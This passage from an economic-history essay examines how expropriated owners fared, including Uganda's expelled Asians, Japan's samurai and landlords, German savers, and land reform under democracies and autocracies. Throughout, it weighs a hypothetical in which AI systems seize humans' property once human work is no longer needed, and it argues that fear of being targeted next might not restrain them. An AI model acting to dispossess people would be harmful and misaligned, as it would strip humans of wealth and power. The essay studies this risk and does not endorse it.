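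In August 1972 General Idi Amin, who had seized power in a coup the year before, gave Uganda's Asians 90 days to leave. The order at first covered only those who weren't Ugandan citizens, but many citizens had to leave too. Their commercial skills and ties to Britain did not deter him. Britain took in about 28,000 of them and cut off aid, but did not stop the expulsion. The families could take almost no money with them. The government handed out about 5,650 of their firms, farms and estates, nearly all to individuals, including many soldiers.

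Many of the new owners sold the goods on the shelves and did not know how to replace them. Two Asian families, the Madhvanis and the Mehtas, had owned the main sugar estates. Sugar output fell from around 140,000 tons a year to a few thousand by the early 1980s. Lost skills were an important cause, but so was looting, which can ruin a business even if its former owner did no work there. Amin's government also murdered a great many people and fell in a war with Tanzania in 1979, so the expulsion explains only part of Uganda's economic collapse.

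Other owners did not stay secure in Uganda. Amin took over British-owned companies and tea estates in December 1972. In 1975 he declared that all land belonged to the public and turned Ugandan landowners' freeholds into leases, although the government enforced this weakly. The spread of the seizures fits Assadi's warning better than anything in the other three cases. But it is hard to know how much of people's fear came from the expulsion, since Amin gave them many other reasons to be afraid.

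Ten years after the expulsion, the people expelled still had almost nothing in Uganda. A 1982 law let them apply to get their property back, and the Madhvani and Mehta families returned to rebuild the sugar industry in partnership with the government. Most other returns came in the 1990s under President Yoweri Museveni, who wanted foreign investment and was under pressure from lenders. Some families reopened businesses, but many sold the buildings they recovered and stayed abroad.

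### Which owners thought they were next

The table sets out the four cases. "After two generations" means the position in the country that took the property.

| | Estonia and Latvia | Turkey | Germany | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held power | elected national majorities | one-party nationalist government | Nazi dictatorship | military dictator |
| Victims' leverage | little after Germany's defeat | commercial skills | skills, mostly until 1935 | skills, ties to Britain |
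| How rulers touched property | seizure of estates | tax and forced sales | forced sales, taxes, seizure | expulsion and seizure |
| After ten years | small farms, city property | fewer firms, some of them new | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| After two generations | almost nothing | little | some restitution | some property returned |
| Damage from lost skills | little | probably moderate | clear in companies that lost managers | severe |
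| Fear among other owners | little sign | little among Muslims | some, mainly over output | probably severe |

Other owners seem to have felt safe when they could see why they were not the target. An Estonian shopkeeper had no noble estate, and a Muslim merchant in Istanbul knew he would not be targeted as a Greek. But in Uganda, Amin was so unpredictable that belonging to the majority offered little protection.

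Assadi uses a poem by the German pastor Martin Niemöller to make the opposite point. In his version, AIs thinking of robbing humans would remember that "first they came for the humans". He explains that Niemöller supported Hitler at first and did not object to discrimination against Jews. Niemöller became a dissident only when the regime turned on Christians with Jewish ancestors, including members of his own congregation. His story shows that persecution can spread further than its supporters expect. But he was not afraid until the danger reached people close to him, and fear that starts so late cannot prevent the first seizure.

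Another of Assadi's examples has the same problem. In the 1830s the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees and other tribes and took their land. Assadi argues that this harmed Americans, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and wars with those tribes became worse. The seizure frightened other Native Americans, but white landowners had little reason to think the government would do the same to them, and many settlers wanted the land.

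Assadi recognizes that some conquerors have taken nearly everything, as British settlers did in Tasmania. He notes that such conquerors often shared no legal system with their victims. But in the cases here, the victims lived under the same law as the people who robbed them. German Jews were thoroughly integrated into the country's economic elite, and the German state dispossessed them through tax offices, decrees and contracts of sale.

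### Owners whose work nobody needs

Rulers have a reason to spare people whose skills they need. This need helped delay the attack on large Jewish firms in Germany, and it was one reason Uganda wanted the sugar families back. Neither government would have had this reason to protect people who only collected dividends.

Humans would be in that position if AIs no longer needed their work. If AIs already ran the companies, taking humans' shares would not remove any managers, and production could continue without interruption. Of the two costs, only the AIs' fear of losing their own property next could still protect human owners.

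How much an AI would fear for its own property depends on whose property the AIs took. If they took it from everyone who did no useful work, an AI that expected to be replaced by a better model would have good reason to worry, as Assadi argues. But if they took it only from humans, an AI could be as sure of its safety as the Muslim merchant was in 1942.

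## Wealth lost through inflation by samurai, East Asian landlords and German savers

If prices double every year, a right to a fixed sum of money buys half as much after one year and an eighth as much after three. A creditor who is repaid in full and on time after three years still loses seven-eighths of his money's purchasing power. Interest of 5% a year barely helps, because after one year he has 1.05 coins for every coin he lent and needs two to buy the same goods.

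Slower inflation has the same effect over a longer time. If prices rise by a fraction *r* each year, a claim to a fixed sum of money keeps 1/(1 + *r*)ⁿ of its value after *n* years. At 13% a year, only about 1% is left after 37 years. Fields, houses, factory shares and bonds payable in rice have no fixed value in money, so their prices can rise with other prices.

Inflation reduces the value of everyone's money, whereas Turkish officials in 1942 could put Greeks and Muslims on separate tax lists. But a government can make one group exchange its property for bonds, which gives that group far more to lose from inflation than anyone else. Japan did this to its samurai in 1876 and to its landlords after 1945.

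### From rice to bonds

The samurai were Japan's hereditary warriors, about 5% of the population. In 1868 a group of them, mostly of low rank, overthrew the country's military ruler, the shogun, and began to govern in the emperor's name. At the time, Japan was divided into nearly 300 domains, each under a lord, or daimyo, who paid his samurai a yearly stipend in rice. Few samurai owned land. Their main wealth was the right to this stipend, which usually passed from father to son.

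The new government abolished the domains in 1871 and took over the samurai's stipends, which cost it about a third of its budget. It first tried a voluntary buyout. In December 1873 it made an offer to samurai who received less than 100 koku of rice a year, paid half in cash and half in bonds, according to the National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend (25Yen)*. (A koku is about 180 liters, roughly what an adult ate in a year.) Holders of hereditary stipends received six years' income. Basco and Tang's *The Samurai Bond* reports that about a third of those eligible had accepted by 1876.

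In 1875 the government began to pay the remaining stipends in cash, using a three-year average of rice prices. This exposed samurai who had been paid in rice to rises in its price. The next year the government replaced all remaining stipends with bonds, and this time nobody could refuse. Basco and Tang reproduce the scale for converting stipends into bonds, which can be used to calculate how much of the old income the interest replaced.

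| Old hereditary income, yen a year | Bonds, in years of old income | Interest rate | Part of old income replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 or more | 5 | 5% | 25% |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 6.5 | 5% | 33% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 7.5 | 5% | 38% |
| 900 to 1,000 | 7.75 | 6% | 47% |
| 100 to 150 | 11 | 6% | 66% |
| 75 to 100 | 11.5 | 7% | 81% |
| under 25 | 14 | 7% | 98% |

The scale cut the incomes of the rich by a much larger share, but they had started with so much more that they could afford it. A lord with an income of 70,000 yen a year got bonds worth 350,000 yen, which paid 17,500 yen a year. A samurai with 30 yen a year got 390 yen in bonds, which paid about 27. Most recipients were closer to the samurai. According to Yonekura's *The Samurai Company*, 84% of the 313,517 recipients held 7% bonds averaging 415 yen, which paid about 29 yen a year. The top 519 people received 18% of the bonds,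 or about 60,500 yen each. For the poorest, the interest came to only a third of what a construction worker in Tokyo earned.

### A rebellion that cheapened the bonds

Samurai had already rebelled in Saga in 1874. In the autumn of 1876, after the government had also forbidden them to wear swords, samurai rebelled again in Kumamoto, Akizuki and Hagi. The largest revolt began in Satsuma in early 1877, when more than 30,000 men followed Saigō Takamori, who had helped lead the revolution nine years before. The government's new army, which included conscripted commoners, defeated them within the year.

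Armed force was the samurai's most obvious leverage, and they used it badly. Yamada (2021), in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, notes that the rebels came from separate domains and didn't coordinate, and that the vast majority of samurai never joined them. The government had given many of the ablest samurai a reason not to rebel by employing them. By one estimate Yamada cites, about 30% of samurai found work with the new state, and former samurai at first held nearly 80% of public posts.

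The war also reduced the real value of the bonds. The government could not borrow enough from the public, because it was already about to issue some 170 million yen of samurai bonds, so it paid for the campaign largely with paper money that nobody could exchange for silver. Shindo (1954), in *The Inflation in the Early Meiji Era*, blames the inflation that followed mainly on this spending. His rice prices show how the buying power of the typical holder's 29 yen changed.

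| | 1877 | 1878 | 1879 | 1880 | 1881 | 1884 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a koku of rice, yen | 5.16 | 6.04 | 8.06 | 10.47 | 10.49 | 5.37 |
| Koku that 29 yen could buy | 5.6 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 5.4 |

Rice prices overstate the loss somewhat, because poor harvests and speculation also pushed them up. An index of major goods in Tokyo rose by 36% between 1877 and 1881. Measured against that index, the interest lost about a quarter of its purchasing power, rather than the half that rice prices suggest.

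After 1881 the finance minister, Matsukata Masayoshi, withdrew paper money and prices fell. By 1884 the interest bought almost as much rice as in 1877 (last column). The government also repaid the bonds as promised, redeeming the last 7% bonds in 1891 and the last 5% bonds in 1906. A samurai who could have lived on something else for seven years would have lost little through inflation.

Most former samurai could not wait for their bonds to recover in value, and selling made their losses permanent. From August 1878 the government bought back 7% bonds at 83 yen for each 100 yen of face value, and in about a year and a half it bought 17% of the whole issue from holders of all types. Others sold to merchants or lost their bonds in business ventures. *Socio-Economic Activities of Former Feudal Lords in the Meiji Japan* (Abe, Shirai and Yuki, 2017) reports that about 90% of former samurai in Tottori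 prefecture had sold by 1882.

Samurai who put their bonds into companies had mixed results. The government lent them money to start businesses, and 46% of the 342 such projects in one survey did well financially. Onoda Cement, which 37 former samurai founded with a government loan in 1881, became one of Japan's two leading cement makers. More than half of samurai households eventually found an income from the state or from business, according to an estimate Yamada cites, and their schooling helped them more than their bonds did.

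### Why the great lords came out richer

The lords had given up far more power than their retainers, but Abe and colleagues conclude that most lords ended up wealthier than before. When they handed their domains to the emperor in 1869, the government guaranteed them a tenth of the domain's tax revenue as household income, and they no longer had to pay thousands of samurai out of it. When the state abolished the domains two years later, it also took over their debts. More than three-quarters of domains had owed over a year's revenue, which helps to explain why the lords resisted so little.

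Inflation then hurt the lords less because they didn't have to sell their bonds, and in fact they weren't free to sell them as they liked. Iwakura Tomomi, a court noble and one of the government's leaders, persuaded them to put their bonds into a new bank, the Fifteenth, which opened in 1877. The bank promptly lent the government 15 million yen at 5% to fight the Satsuma rebels, so the lords' compensation helped to pay for putting down a revolt by their former retainers. In return for the loan, the nobles received special privileges.

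The lords invested in railways, insurance and cotton mills, both through the bank and on their own account, while merchants were still wary of such ventures. By 1897, 26 of the hundred largest shareholders in a survey of 331 companies were nobles, and nobles held 11% of all the shares. The Kikkawa family's yearly income rose from about 58,000 yen in 1892 to 530,000 in 1909, when 84% of it came from shares. Beren thinks Britain's landowners failed to make a similar move, but the Japanese lords had stewards to choose their investments and a government telling them where to start.

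The nobles eventually fell behind. In 1907 they held only 2% of the shares in a larger survey, and the top ten holders included no former lord. New businessmen's holdings had grown faster, but the nobles also held fewer shares than before, possibly in part because the state had just nationalized the main railways. In 1927 the Fifteenth Bank closed. *Japan's Finances*, a newspaper report from that April, counted 322 members of the House of Peers among the bank's depositors. Most of the great families stayed rich until 1946, seventy years after they had received their bonds, when a one-time tax took up to 90% of the largest fortunes.

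### Japanese landlords and the price of rice

Landowners gained from the inflation of 1877–81, which was ruining bondholders, because they paid a land tax fixed in money and collected rent in rice. Tenants farmed 31% of the land in 1873, 37% ten years later, and close to half by the Second World War.

After the Second World War, Japanese landlords had to accept fixed sums for their land. The American-led occupation governed Japan and wanted to break the landlords' power in the villages. From 1946, the state bought all the tenanted land of absentee landlords, and any tenanted land that resident landlords owned above about one hectare (four in Hokkaido). An official account, *Japan's post-war agricultural land reform and subsequent agricultural land system*, puts the total at 1.74 million hectares, which went to 4.75 million tenants.

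The price of a rice field was about 40 times its official rental value. For an average field of a tenth of a hectare this came to some 760 yen, mostly payable in bonds over as long as thirty years, with interest of about 3.6%. The government worked out this formula in autumn 1945 and never changed it, although prices were soaring. At the official rice price, which was well below the black-market one, the payment for that field would have bought:

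| Date | Official price of 150 kg of rice | Rice that 760 yen bought |
|---|---|---|
| autumn 1945 | 150 yen | 760 kg |
| 1949 | 4,600 yen | 25 kg |
| 1950 | 6,200 yen | 18 kg |

The field yielded about 300 kg a year. At the original price level, a landlord who sold it would have received enough to buy two and a half harvests. By 1950 the same sum bought about 6% of one harvest, and the former tenant could easily pay off the farm. Some landlords complained early on that a bale of rice, at more than 1,200 yen, already cost enough to buy a tenth of a hectare.

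Some landlords sued, since the new constitution required just compensation for property. In December 1953 the Supreme Court ruled that the price had been just, because compensation had to be reasonable but did not always have to match the market price. The constitution required only "just" compensation, so it did not protect the landlords from inflation between when the state fixed the price and when they could spend the money.

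Many of the landlords were not rich, and few became destitute. They could keep up to about three hectares in all if they farmed part of it themselves, and the reform did not apply to forests. Ten years later a typical former landlord was a fairly prosperous farmer, often still with some standing in the village. The greatest loss came in the 1960s, when cities spread and former tenants sold building plots for sums the old owners could have lived on for years.

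### Bonds in rice and shares in cement

South Korea and Taiwan tried to tie landlords' compensation to the harvest. Landlords in both countries had little power to resist giving up their land. South Korea faced a communist rival that had already given land away, and Taiwan's Nationalist rulers had come from the mainland and owed the island's landowners nothing.

Under South Korea's land reform law, in its final form of March 1950, a landlord could keep about three hectares, and the state paid him one and a half years' harvest for the rest. For a field that yielded 100 sacks of rice a year, it owed him 150 sacks, in five yearly installments of 30. But it paid in cash, at a price it set itself. If that price was 40% of the market price, the money for 30 sacks bought only 12, so over five years the landlord got the value of 60 sacks instead of 150. If each payment also came a year late, and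 prices had doubled in the meantime, he got the value of 30.

War broke out that June, and all of this happened to some extent. Official prices stayed far below market prices, the state fell years behind on bond payments, and refugees in Busan sold their bonds for a small fraction of face value to buy food. Landlords who had sold their land privately did better, at least if they had put the money into durable assets. Between 1945 and 1950, landlords sold tenants about as much land as the reform later redistributed.

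Taiwan's landlords got better terms. The economists Kim and Wang describe a reform in three stages. In 1949 the government capped rents at 37.5% of the harvest. It then sold public land, and in 1953 it bought private tenanted land above about three hectares of average paddy. The price was two and a half harvests, or 250 sacks' worth for the same 100-sack field. The state paid 70% in bonds whose value followed the crop (rice for paddy, sweet potatoes for dry land), repaid over ten years with 4% interest, and 30% in shares of four state companies.

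The crop bonds protected the owner from inflation, as the Korean ones were supposed to, by paying about 22 sacks a year for ten years. This was still a poor bargain. He had been getting 37.5 sacks a year at the capped rent, with no end date, so the whole payment equaled less than seven years' rent. Irish landlords under the Wyndham Act had received 22 years' rent, in cash.

| | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
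|---|---|---|---|
| Price of land | about 2.5 harvests when set | 1.5 harvests | 2.5 harvests |
| Form of payment | mostly bonds in fixed yen | bonds in grain, paid in cash at an official price | 70% crop bonds, 30% shares |
| Period | up to 30 years | 5 years, with long delays | 10 years |
| What inflation did | took nearly all of it | took much of it | little to the crop bonds |

### Did landlords become industrialists?

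Taiwan's reform turned some landlords into industrialists, the result its admirers often cite, but most landlords received only a few shares in companies they knew nothing about. About 106,000 households gave up land, on average only 1.3 hectares each. Many quickly sold their shares at well below face value, and families like the Koos were among the buyers. The Koos, who were large landowners, are the best example of landlords who became industrialists. They took control of Taiwan Cement, one of the four companies, and built a business group around it.

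The Korean version of the story has a similar weakness. Landlords could use their bonds to pay for factories that the state had taken over from the Japanese, and some historians see this as the start of Korean capitalism. But others have found rather few landlords among the buyers. Traders could buy bonds cheaply from desperate owners and use them at face value to pay for a factory. If a trader paid 20 for bonds with a face value of 100, four-fifths of the landlord's compensation went to the trader.

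Some landlord families became major industrialists, but often they had gone into business before the reform. The Kims of Gochang founded a textile company in 1919, and in 1938 Lee Byung-chul, a landlord's son, opened the trading business that became Samsung. For them, as for the richest British dukes, the important decision was to own other assets before they were forced to give up their farmland. These accounts mostly follow successful families, so it is hard to say how the ordinary landlord's family fared over two generations.

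### German savers and the end of the mark

Germany's savers chose to hold nominal claims, though they came under strong patriotic pressure during the First World War. The government sold nine war loans between 1914 and 1918, raising about 98 billion marks at 5% interest. Households, savings banks, charities and companies bought them. Before the war, cautious people had also put their money into mortgages, directly or through a bank, because a loan against land seemed as safe as the land.

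The German savers were not a ruling class as the samurai were, though the richer ones in Prussia had lost their extra voting weight in 1918. The new republic inherited the war debt and the paper money that had helped finance the war. It kept printing money to cover its deficits and, in 1923, to support workers resisting the French occupation of the Ruhr.

By November 1923 a trillion paper marks were worth one prewar mark, so the state's war debt of about 154 billion marks was worth about 15 prewar pfennigs. In September a loaf of bread in Berlin had cost about 1.5 million marks, so a farmer who had borrowed 50,000 marks on his land in 1913 could repay the loan with a thirtieth of the price of a loaf. Until that autumn the courts generally treated paper marks as equal to prewar marks, and creditors had to accept such payments.

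Debtors gained what the savers lost. The biggest debtor was the state, followed by landowners, house owners and industrial companies. Inflation freed the Junkers of the mortgages on their estates, although no government intended to help them. House owners gained less than it seemed, because rents were strictly controlled and, from 1924, a special tax on old houses took back part of the benefit.

### The revaluation of 1925

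The creditors had formed a national association of mortgage holders and savers in 1922, and judges sympathized with them. On November 28, 1923, Germany's highest civil court ruled that a debtor who repaid a mortgage in worthless paper money might be violating the principle of good faith. When the government considered banning the revaluation of debts, the court's judges publicly warned that they might not enforce such a ban. The government gave way in February 1924 and granted mortgage holders 15% of their mortgages' original gold value.

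Nationalist politicians promised much more in that year's elections. In July 1925, with Nationalists in the cabinet, parliament settled on a rate of 25% for mortgages. A second law, passed at the same time, covered the government's own bonds. The table applies the main rates to a claim of 10,000 marks from 1913.

| Type of claim | Rate | New marks |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | 25% | 2,500 |
| Company bond | 15%, plus a possible share of profits for long-term holders | 1,500 |
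| Savings bank deposit | at least 12.5% | 1,250 |
| Government bond held since before July 1920 | 12.5%, repaid by lottery over thirty years | 1,250 |
| Government bond bought later | 2.5% | 250 |
| Ordinary bank account or cash | nothing | 0 |

A mortgage lender could point to a house or farm that still stood and an owner who had gained from the lender's loss. It was harder for the holder of a war bond to say who should pay. The state set the terms for its own debt, and it repaid its creditors less generously than it made mortgage borrowers repay theirs. It did at least treat early and late buyers of its bonds differently, so speculators who had bought old bonds for almost nothing did not share fully in the relief.

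Even a mortgage holder, who was due to get back a quarter of his money, could not demand the principal until 1932. Interest started at 1.2% and reached 5% only in 1928, when new mortgages paid considerably more. Many savers felt cheated twice, first by the inflation and then by the Nationalists. Some founded a party to demand full revaluation, but it won less than 2% of the vote in 1928. Others had been ready to expropriate the princes in the 1926 referendum.

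Ten years after the inflation, a family that had lived on mortgages and bonds had perhaps an eighth to a quarter of its old capital. In 1948 West Germany's currency reform turned 100 old marks in a bank account into 6.50 new ones, and the family lost most of what it had saved since the inflation. This time, a 1952 law made the owners of surviving property pay half of the 1948 value of their assets, above an allowance, in installments over thirty years. The money was used to compensate refugees, people who had been bombed out and some savers.

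*Wealth and Its Distribution in Germany, 1895–2018* (Albers, Bartels and Schularick, 2022) uses tax records, surveys and lists of the rich to track how wealth was divided. The richest 1% held close to half of all wealth in 1895 and 27% in 2018, and nearly all of the fall took place between 1914 and 1952. The paper attributes the fall mainly to the interwar years and the tax after the Second World War. But the top 1% and the savers ruined by inflation were different groups. A rich family might lose its bonds but gain just as much when inflation wiped out its company's debts, while a retired teacher with a savings book had no debts to offset the loss. Inflation can therefore ruin a whole class of modest rentiers without a similarly large effect on the share of the very rich.

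### The slower ruin of the French rentiers

French savers had no single year of terrible losses to organize around. Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal, in *Inherited vs Self-Made Wealth* (2014), used records of inheritances and marriages to study Paris from 1872 to 1937. They defined rentiers as people who had consumed more than they earned from work, and so died with less than their inheritance would have grown to. Rentiers were about 10% of Parisians and owned about 70% of the city's wealth. Much of it was in French and foreign bonds.

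The foreign part included Russian bonds, which the Bolsheviks repudiated in 1918. France kept paying interest on its own bonds in francs, but French prices rose about a hundredfold between 1913 and 1950, or a little over 13% a year. A widow who received 5,000 francs a year from government bonds in 1913 was comfortable. In 1950 her heirs still received 5,000 francs a year, which bought what 50 francs had bought in 1913. Rent control kept landlords' incomes from rising with prices, so an apartment building in Paris protected its owner less than one would expect of a real asset.

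French rentiers could vote throughout, and there were enough bondholders for politicians to court them. They got a government in 1926 that stopped the first inflation, but two years later it fixed the franc at a fifth of its prewar value in gold, which made most of their loss permanent. They lost their wealth because every government had more urgent things to pay for than a stable currency, not because anyone had decided to expropriate them.

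### What the owners held and whether they could organize

The same inflation treated people very differently depending on what they owned when it began.

| Form of wealth | Who held it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed money | ordinary samurai, Japanese landlords, German and French savers | large losses, unless prices fell again and the owner could wait |
| Claim tied to a crop | Korean and Taiwanese landlords | kept its value in Taiwan, lost much of it where the state set the price |
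| Shares | Japan's great lords, the Koo family | could outgrow the loss, mostly for owners rich enough to hold on |
| Land | Japanese landlords before 1945, indebted German farmers | gained from inflation, but easy to tax, regulate or take |

Indexation therefore protects wealth only as well as the index tracks prices. Korean bonds were denominated in sacks of rice, but the government could pay holders less than the rice was worth by announcing a low price for it. Land doesn't depend on an index, but its owners can't move or hide it. In Japan, it was the best asset to own in 1880 and one of the worst in 1946. Shares did well for the Japanese lords, who could wait out a bad decade, but small owners who received shares in Taiwan often had to sell them.

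Organization helped most when it produced a specific demand that courts or parties could act on. German mortgage holders were scattered across the country, but they organized and raised the share of their wealth they recovered from nothing to 15% and then to 25%. Japan's former landlords also formed leagues, and they voted loyally for the ruling conservatives. In 1965 parliament granted them extra payments of up to 1 million yen each, in ten-year bonds that paid no interest. The samurai who rebelled got less than either group. Their risings were local, they had no common demand that the government could meet cheaply, and suppressing them caused the inflation that reduced samurai wealth.

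Even successful campaigns recovered only part of the loss, and long after it had happened. The great lords did better because there were fewer than 300 of them and they acted together before prices rose. Acemoglu and Robinson's model would predict that a small group with a lot at stake could do this, but it would not have predicted the success of the German savers, who were far more numerous. The savers had a court that would hear them and an upcoming election, neither of which Korean landlords had in 1951.

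## Which governments take land, in evidence across countries

Japan's landlords lost their fields under a foreign occupation, and Taiwan's lost theirs to a party that had retreated from the mainland. Prussia's landowners kept their estates through fourteen years of democracy and then lost them to the Soviet army. In none of these cases did newly enfranchised voters take the land. But in Estonia, an elected assembly took the nobles' estates in 1919. To learn which is more typical, we have to look at many countries, including those where landowners kept their land.

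People fear that majorities will confiscate wealth because voters with below-average incomes gain from redistribution. Suppose the average income is 100, and the voter in the middle of the income distribution earns 60. If the government taxes everyone 10% and shares out the money equally, this voter pays 6 and receives 10, a gain of 4. When poorer people gain the vote, the middle voter is someone poorer. If that person earns 40, they gain 6 from the same tax. Landowners look like an especially easy target because they can't move their land abroad.

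### Counting land reforms

The political scientist Michael Albertus tested this fear in his 2015 book *Autocracy and Redistribution*. He collected data on every Latin American country from about 1930 to 2008, and on the rest of the world from 1900. Kay (2019) calls it probably the most comprehensive statistical study of land reform so far, in the review essay *Land Reform in Latin America*. Albertus separates three policies that other writers often group together.

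| Type | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Land redistribution | takes private land for less than its value, or for nothing, and gives it to the land-poor | Estonia in 1919 |
| Land negotiation | buys private land at market value or more and passes it on | British-funded purchases in Kenya |
| Land colonization | gives state-owned land to settlers | settlement of the Amazon frontier |

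Kay objects that colonization is hardly land reform, since governments often use it to avoid touching large estates. For the owners, though, the distinction between the first two types matters more, because it separates those who lost wealth from those who exchanged it for money. This distinction can be hard to draw when inflation erodes the payment, as it did in Japan.

In the chapter *Latin America in Comparative Perspective*, Albertus (2015) counts 54 episodes of land redistribution in 45 countries outside Latin America since 1900. More than 80% of them happened when the people running the government didn't rely on large landowners for support and few institutions could stop the government from acting. Nearly all the others were minor. *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (2022) cites Albertus's estimate that Latin American governments expropriated and redistributed 128 million hectares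 between 1930 and 2008, slightly more than the area of South Africa.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often both conditions held. If they held in half of all the years in which countries could have had a reform, reform was four times as likely in those years as in the others, but if they held in three-quarters, it was only a third more likely. To address this, Albertus also ran a global analysis that included the years without reform, and redistribution was again most frequent when both conditions held.

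Both conditions are more common in autocracies. In the book's *Introduction* (2015), Albertus writes that democracy "has rarely been threatening to landowners" and has quite often saved them. A reform in a democracy can fail because the legislature cuts off the money, officials side with the landowners, or judges strike down the law. In another chapter, *A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America*, he adds that democracies with few such obstacles are more likely to redistribute than those with many. This helps to explain Estonia, where the assembly was democratic but had a single chamber and was still writing the country's first constitution, so the nobles had no upper house or established court to appeal to.

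Bagnall (2025), in *Land Reform and Political Change in the Postcolonial World*, found a similar pattern among 123 reforms in 101 developing countries between 1945 and 2020. In 86 market-oriented reforms, which were more common in democracies, governments relied mainly on voluntary transfers and protected property rights. The other 37 involved expropriation, collective farms or land distributed by the state, and were concentrated in authoritarian countries. Foreign donors often made aid conditional on market-oriented reform, so voters' preferences may not explain the whole difference.

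### Why Peru's generals took the estates

Peru's generals took landlords' fields on a huge scale, though their reason for doing so is less obvious than a poor voter's would be. In 1961 the largest 1% of Peruvian landowners held 80% of private land. An elected president, Fernando Belaúnde, got a land reform law through Congress in 1964, but landowners' allies amended it until it was nearly useless. General Juan Velasco overthrew him in 1968. Over the next twelve years the military government took about 15,000 properties, or 45% of all farmland, according to Albertus's *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy*. The owners received mostly bonds, which hyperinflation made nearly worthless in the late 1980s.

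Albertus thinks a dictator gains from such a reform by removing rivals who could finance the next coup and by proving to the officers who put him in power that he won't desert them for richer allies. Peru's landed families had influenced the army's budget and training, owned newspapers, and called on officers to overthrow governments they disliked. Once they were gone, the military doubled in size and its funding more than quintupled. The landowners' considerable leverage gave their rulers a reason to destroy them, much as white farmers' support for the opposition did in Zimbabwe.

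To test this explanation, Albertus compared Peru's 23 departments year by year. The government expropriated more where a few people owned most of the land. Departments with fairly high land inequality (one standard deviation above the average) had twice as many expropriations as those with fairly low inequality (one standard deviation below). The government did not concentrate on the poorest areas, or consistently on those where guerrillas had fought in 1965. But any reform that takes large estates will take more where there are more of them, whatever its motive. In addition, most of Velasco's closest allies came from poor provincial families and favored reform on principle.

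The generals also found a way around the fear that Assadi relies on. They first set a limit on how much land a person could keep, which gave owners below it little reason to defend those above it, and then they lowered the limit. The smaller owners either failed to foresee this or saw no way to resist an army.

Albertus finds that autocrats in 12 of 18 Latin American countries carried out at least one large seizure of land, banks or natural resource companies between 1935 and 2008. The median leader who did so stayed in office for 5 years, compared with 1.5 years for all the region's autocrats. Expropriation may have helped them stay in power, as Albertus argues, but leaders who lasted longer also had more time to expropriate.

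### Doubts about the pattern

The evidence depends heavily on which governments count as autocracies. In Mexico, one party won every presidential election for seventy years. Mexican presidents make up six of the 31 leaders on Albertus's list of Latin American expropriators, and the country gave around half its arable land to peasant communities, so classifying it differently would noticeably change the region's record.

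Kay asks whether Albertus pays enough attention to autocrats who prevented or reversed land reform. Chile's military government, for example, returned a good deal of expropriated land after 1973. A landowner might therefore be safer under a dictator than in any democracy, or might lose everything, depending on whether the dictator needed him.

Kay reports that Ethan Kapstein's 2017 book *Seeds of Stability* found no strong evidence that autocracies were more likely to carry out land reform, and criticized Albertus for playing down the role of foreign powers. Miguel Carter, who edited a book on Brazil's landless movement, agrees with Albertus that the most radical reforms happened outside democracies, but notes that they usually followed a revolution or a foreign occupation. If so, the revolution or occupation may have mattered more than the type of government that followed.

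Hectares are also a crude measure of what owners lost, since a hectare of irrigated sugar is worth far more than one of dry pasture. A reviewer in *Book reviews* (*economic sociology*, 2026) similarly criticizes Albertus's later book, *Land Power* (2025), for largely overlooking how the value of land is distributed.

*Land Power* covers a longer period and traces what happened after land changed hands. Albertus calls the upheavals of the past two centuries the Great Reshuffle, which Chicago Review of Books (2025) describes as running from the French Revolution to Soviet and Maoist collectivization. He includes what he calls settler reforms, in which governments took land from Indigenous people (Sojourners, *Property Rights and Wrongs*). These reforms qualify the earlier finding, because the United States and Australia elected their governments while settlers were taking Indigenous land. Democracy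 protected landowners who belonged to the political community but did little for the Indigenous people losing land, most of whom could not vote.

People who received land from autocrats were not secure either. Albertus (2020), in *Evidence on the Rise and Fall of Property Rights Gaps*, found that authoritarian reformers in Latin America tended to hand out land without full property rights. A farmer who can't sell or mortgage his plot still depends on the government that gave it to him.

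### Constitutions written by the losers

Democracies differ widely in how much they redistribute, and part of the reason may be who wrote their constitutions. Albertus and Menaldo (2013) used global data for 1972–2008 and found that democracies redistributed more than autocracies only if the old elite had been weak during the transition, for instance because it faced a revolution. New democracies also redistributed more if they did not operate under a constitution written by the outgoing elite. The result held for three measures of redistribution.

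In Chile, General Augusto Pinochet's government wrote such a constitution in 1980, ten years before it gave up power. In the December 1989 election, his opponents won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats. But the constitution added nine appointed senators, so the winners held 22 of 47 seats and could pass nothing there without help from the other side. Each district elected two members, and an alliance won both seats only if it got twice as many votes as the runner-up. When two alliances competed, just over a third of the vote was therefore enough to win half the seats.

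Albertus and Menaldo's 2018 book *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, which uses data from 1800 onwards, lists other devices of this kind, including legal immunity for former rulers, friendly constitutional courts and high thresholds for amendments. It also cites South Africa as a democracy whose disappointed citizens want more radical redistribution.

These protections can weaken as the people they were written for retire or die. Chile abolished its appointed senators in 2005, seven years after Pinochet gave up command of the army and a year before he died, and first used a new electoral system in 2017. But voters rejected proposals for an entirely new constitution in 2022 and 2023. Sweden, another of Albertus and Menaldo's cases, once gave richer people more votes in local elections, and local councils chose the upper house of parliament. It ended the weighting in 1918,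 after revolutions abroad frightened conservatives. Sweden later built one of the world's most generous welfare states, yet the Wallenberg family still has controlling stakes in some of its largest companies.

An elite strong enough to write the constitution can also resist taxes in other ways, so the constitution may partly reflect the elite's power rather than create it. Albertus and Menaldo try to separate the constitution's effect from that of the elite's existing power with instrumental variables, a technique that looks for something that affected who wrote the constitution but had no other influence on redistribution. It is hard to be sure that any historical event had no other influence.

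### Higher taxes without more equality

If majorities were willing and able to take from the rich, inequality should fall after a country becomes democratic. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, found that democracy raises tax revenue as a share of national income but has no consistent effect on inequality. They also found some evidence that inequality tends to rise after democratization where land ownership is very unequal, the opposite of what landowners had feared.

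Taxes can rise without making incomes more equal if the middle class pays much of the tax and receives much of the benefit. Democracy may also open careers to people the old regime kept out, and some of them become rich. A VoxEU summary of the research discusses a third possibility, the "captured democracy" of Acemoglu and Robinson's 2008 model, in which the old elite uses de facto power to offset what it lost at the polls.

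The old elite could gain from democratization. CDEP's *Democracy, Inequality, and Economic Development* (2016) reports that the same team found a 20% increase in national income over the 25 years after a democratic transition. A family that kept the same share of national income would have 20% more income than without the transition.

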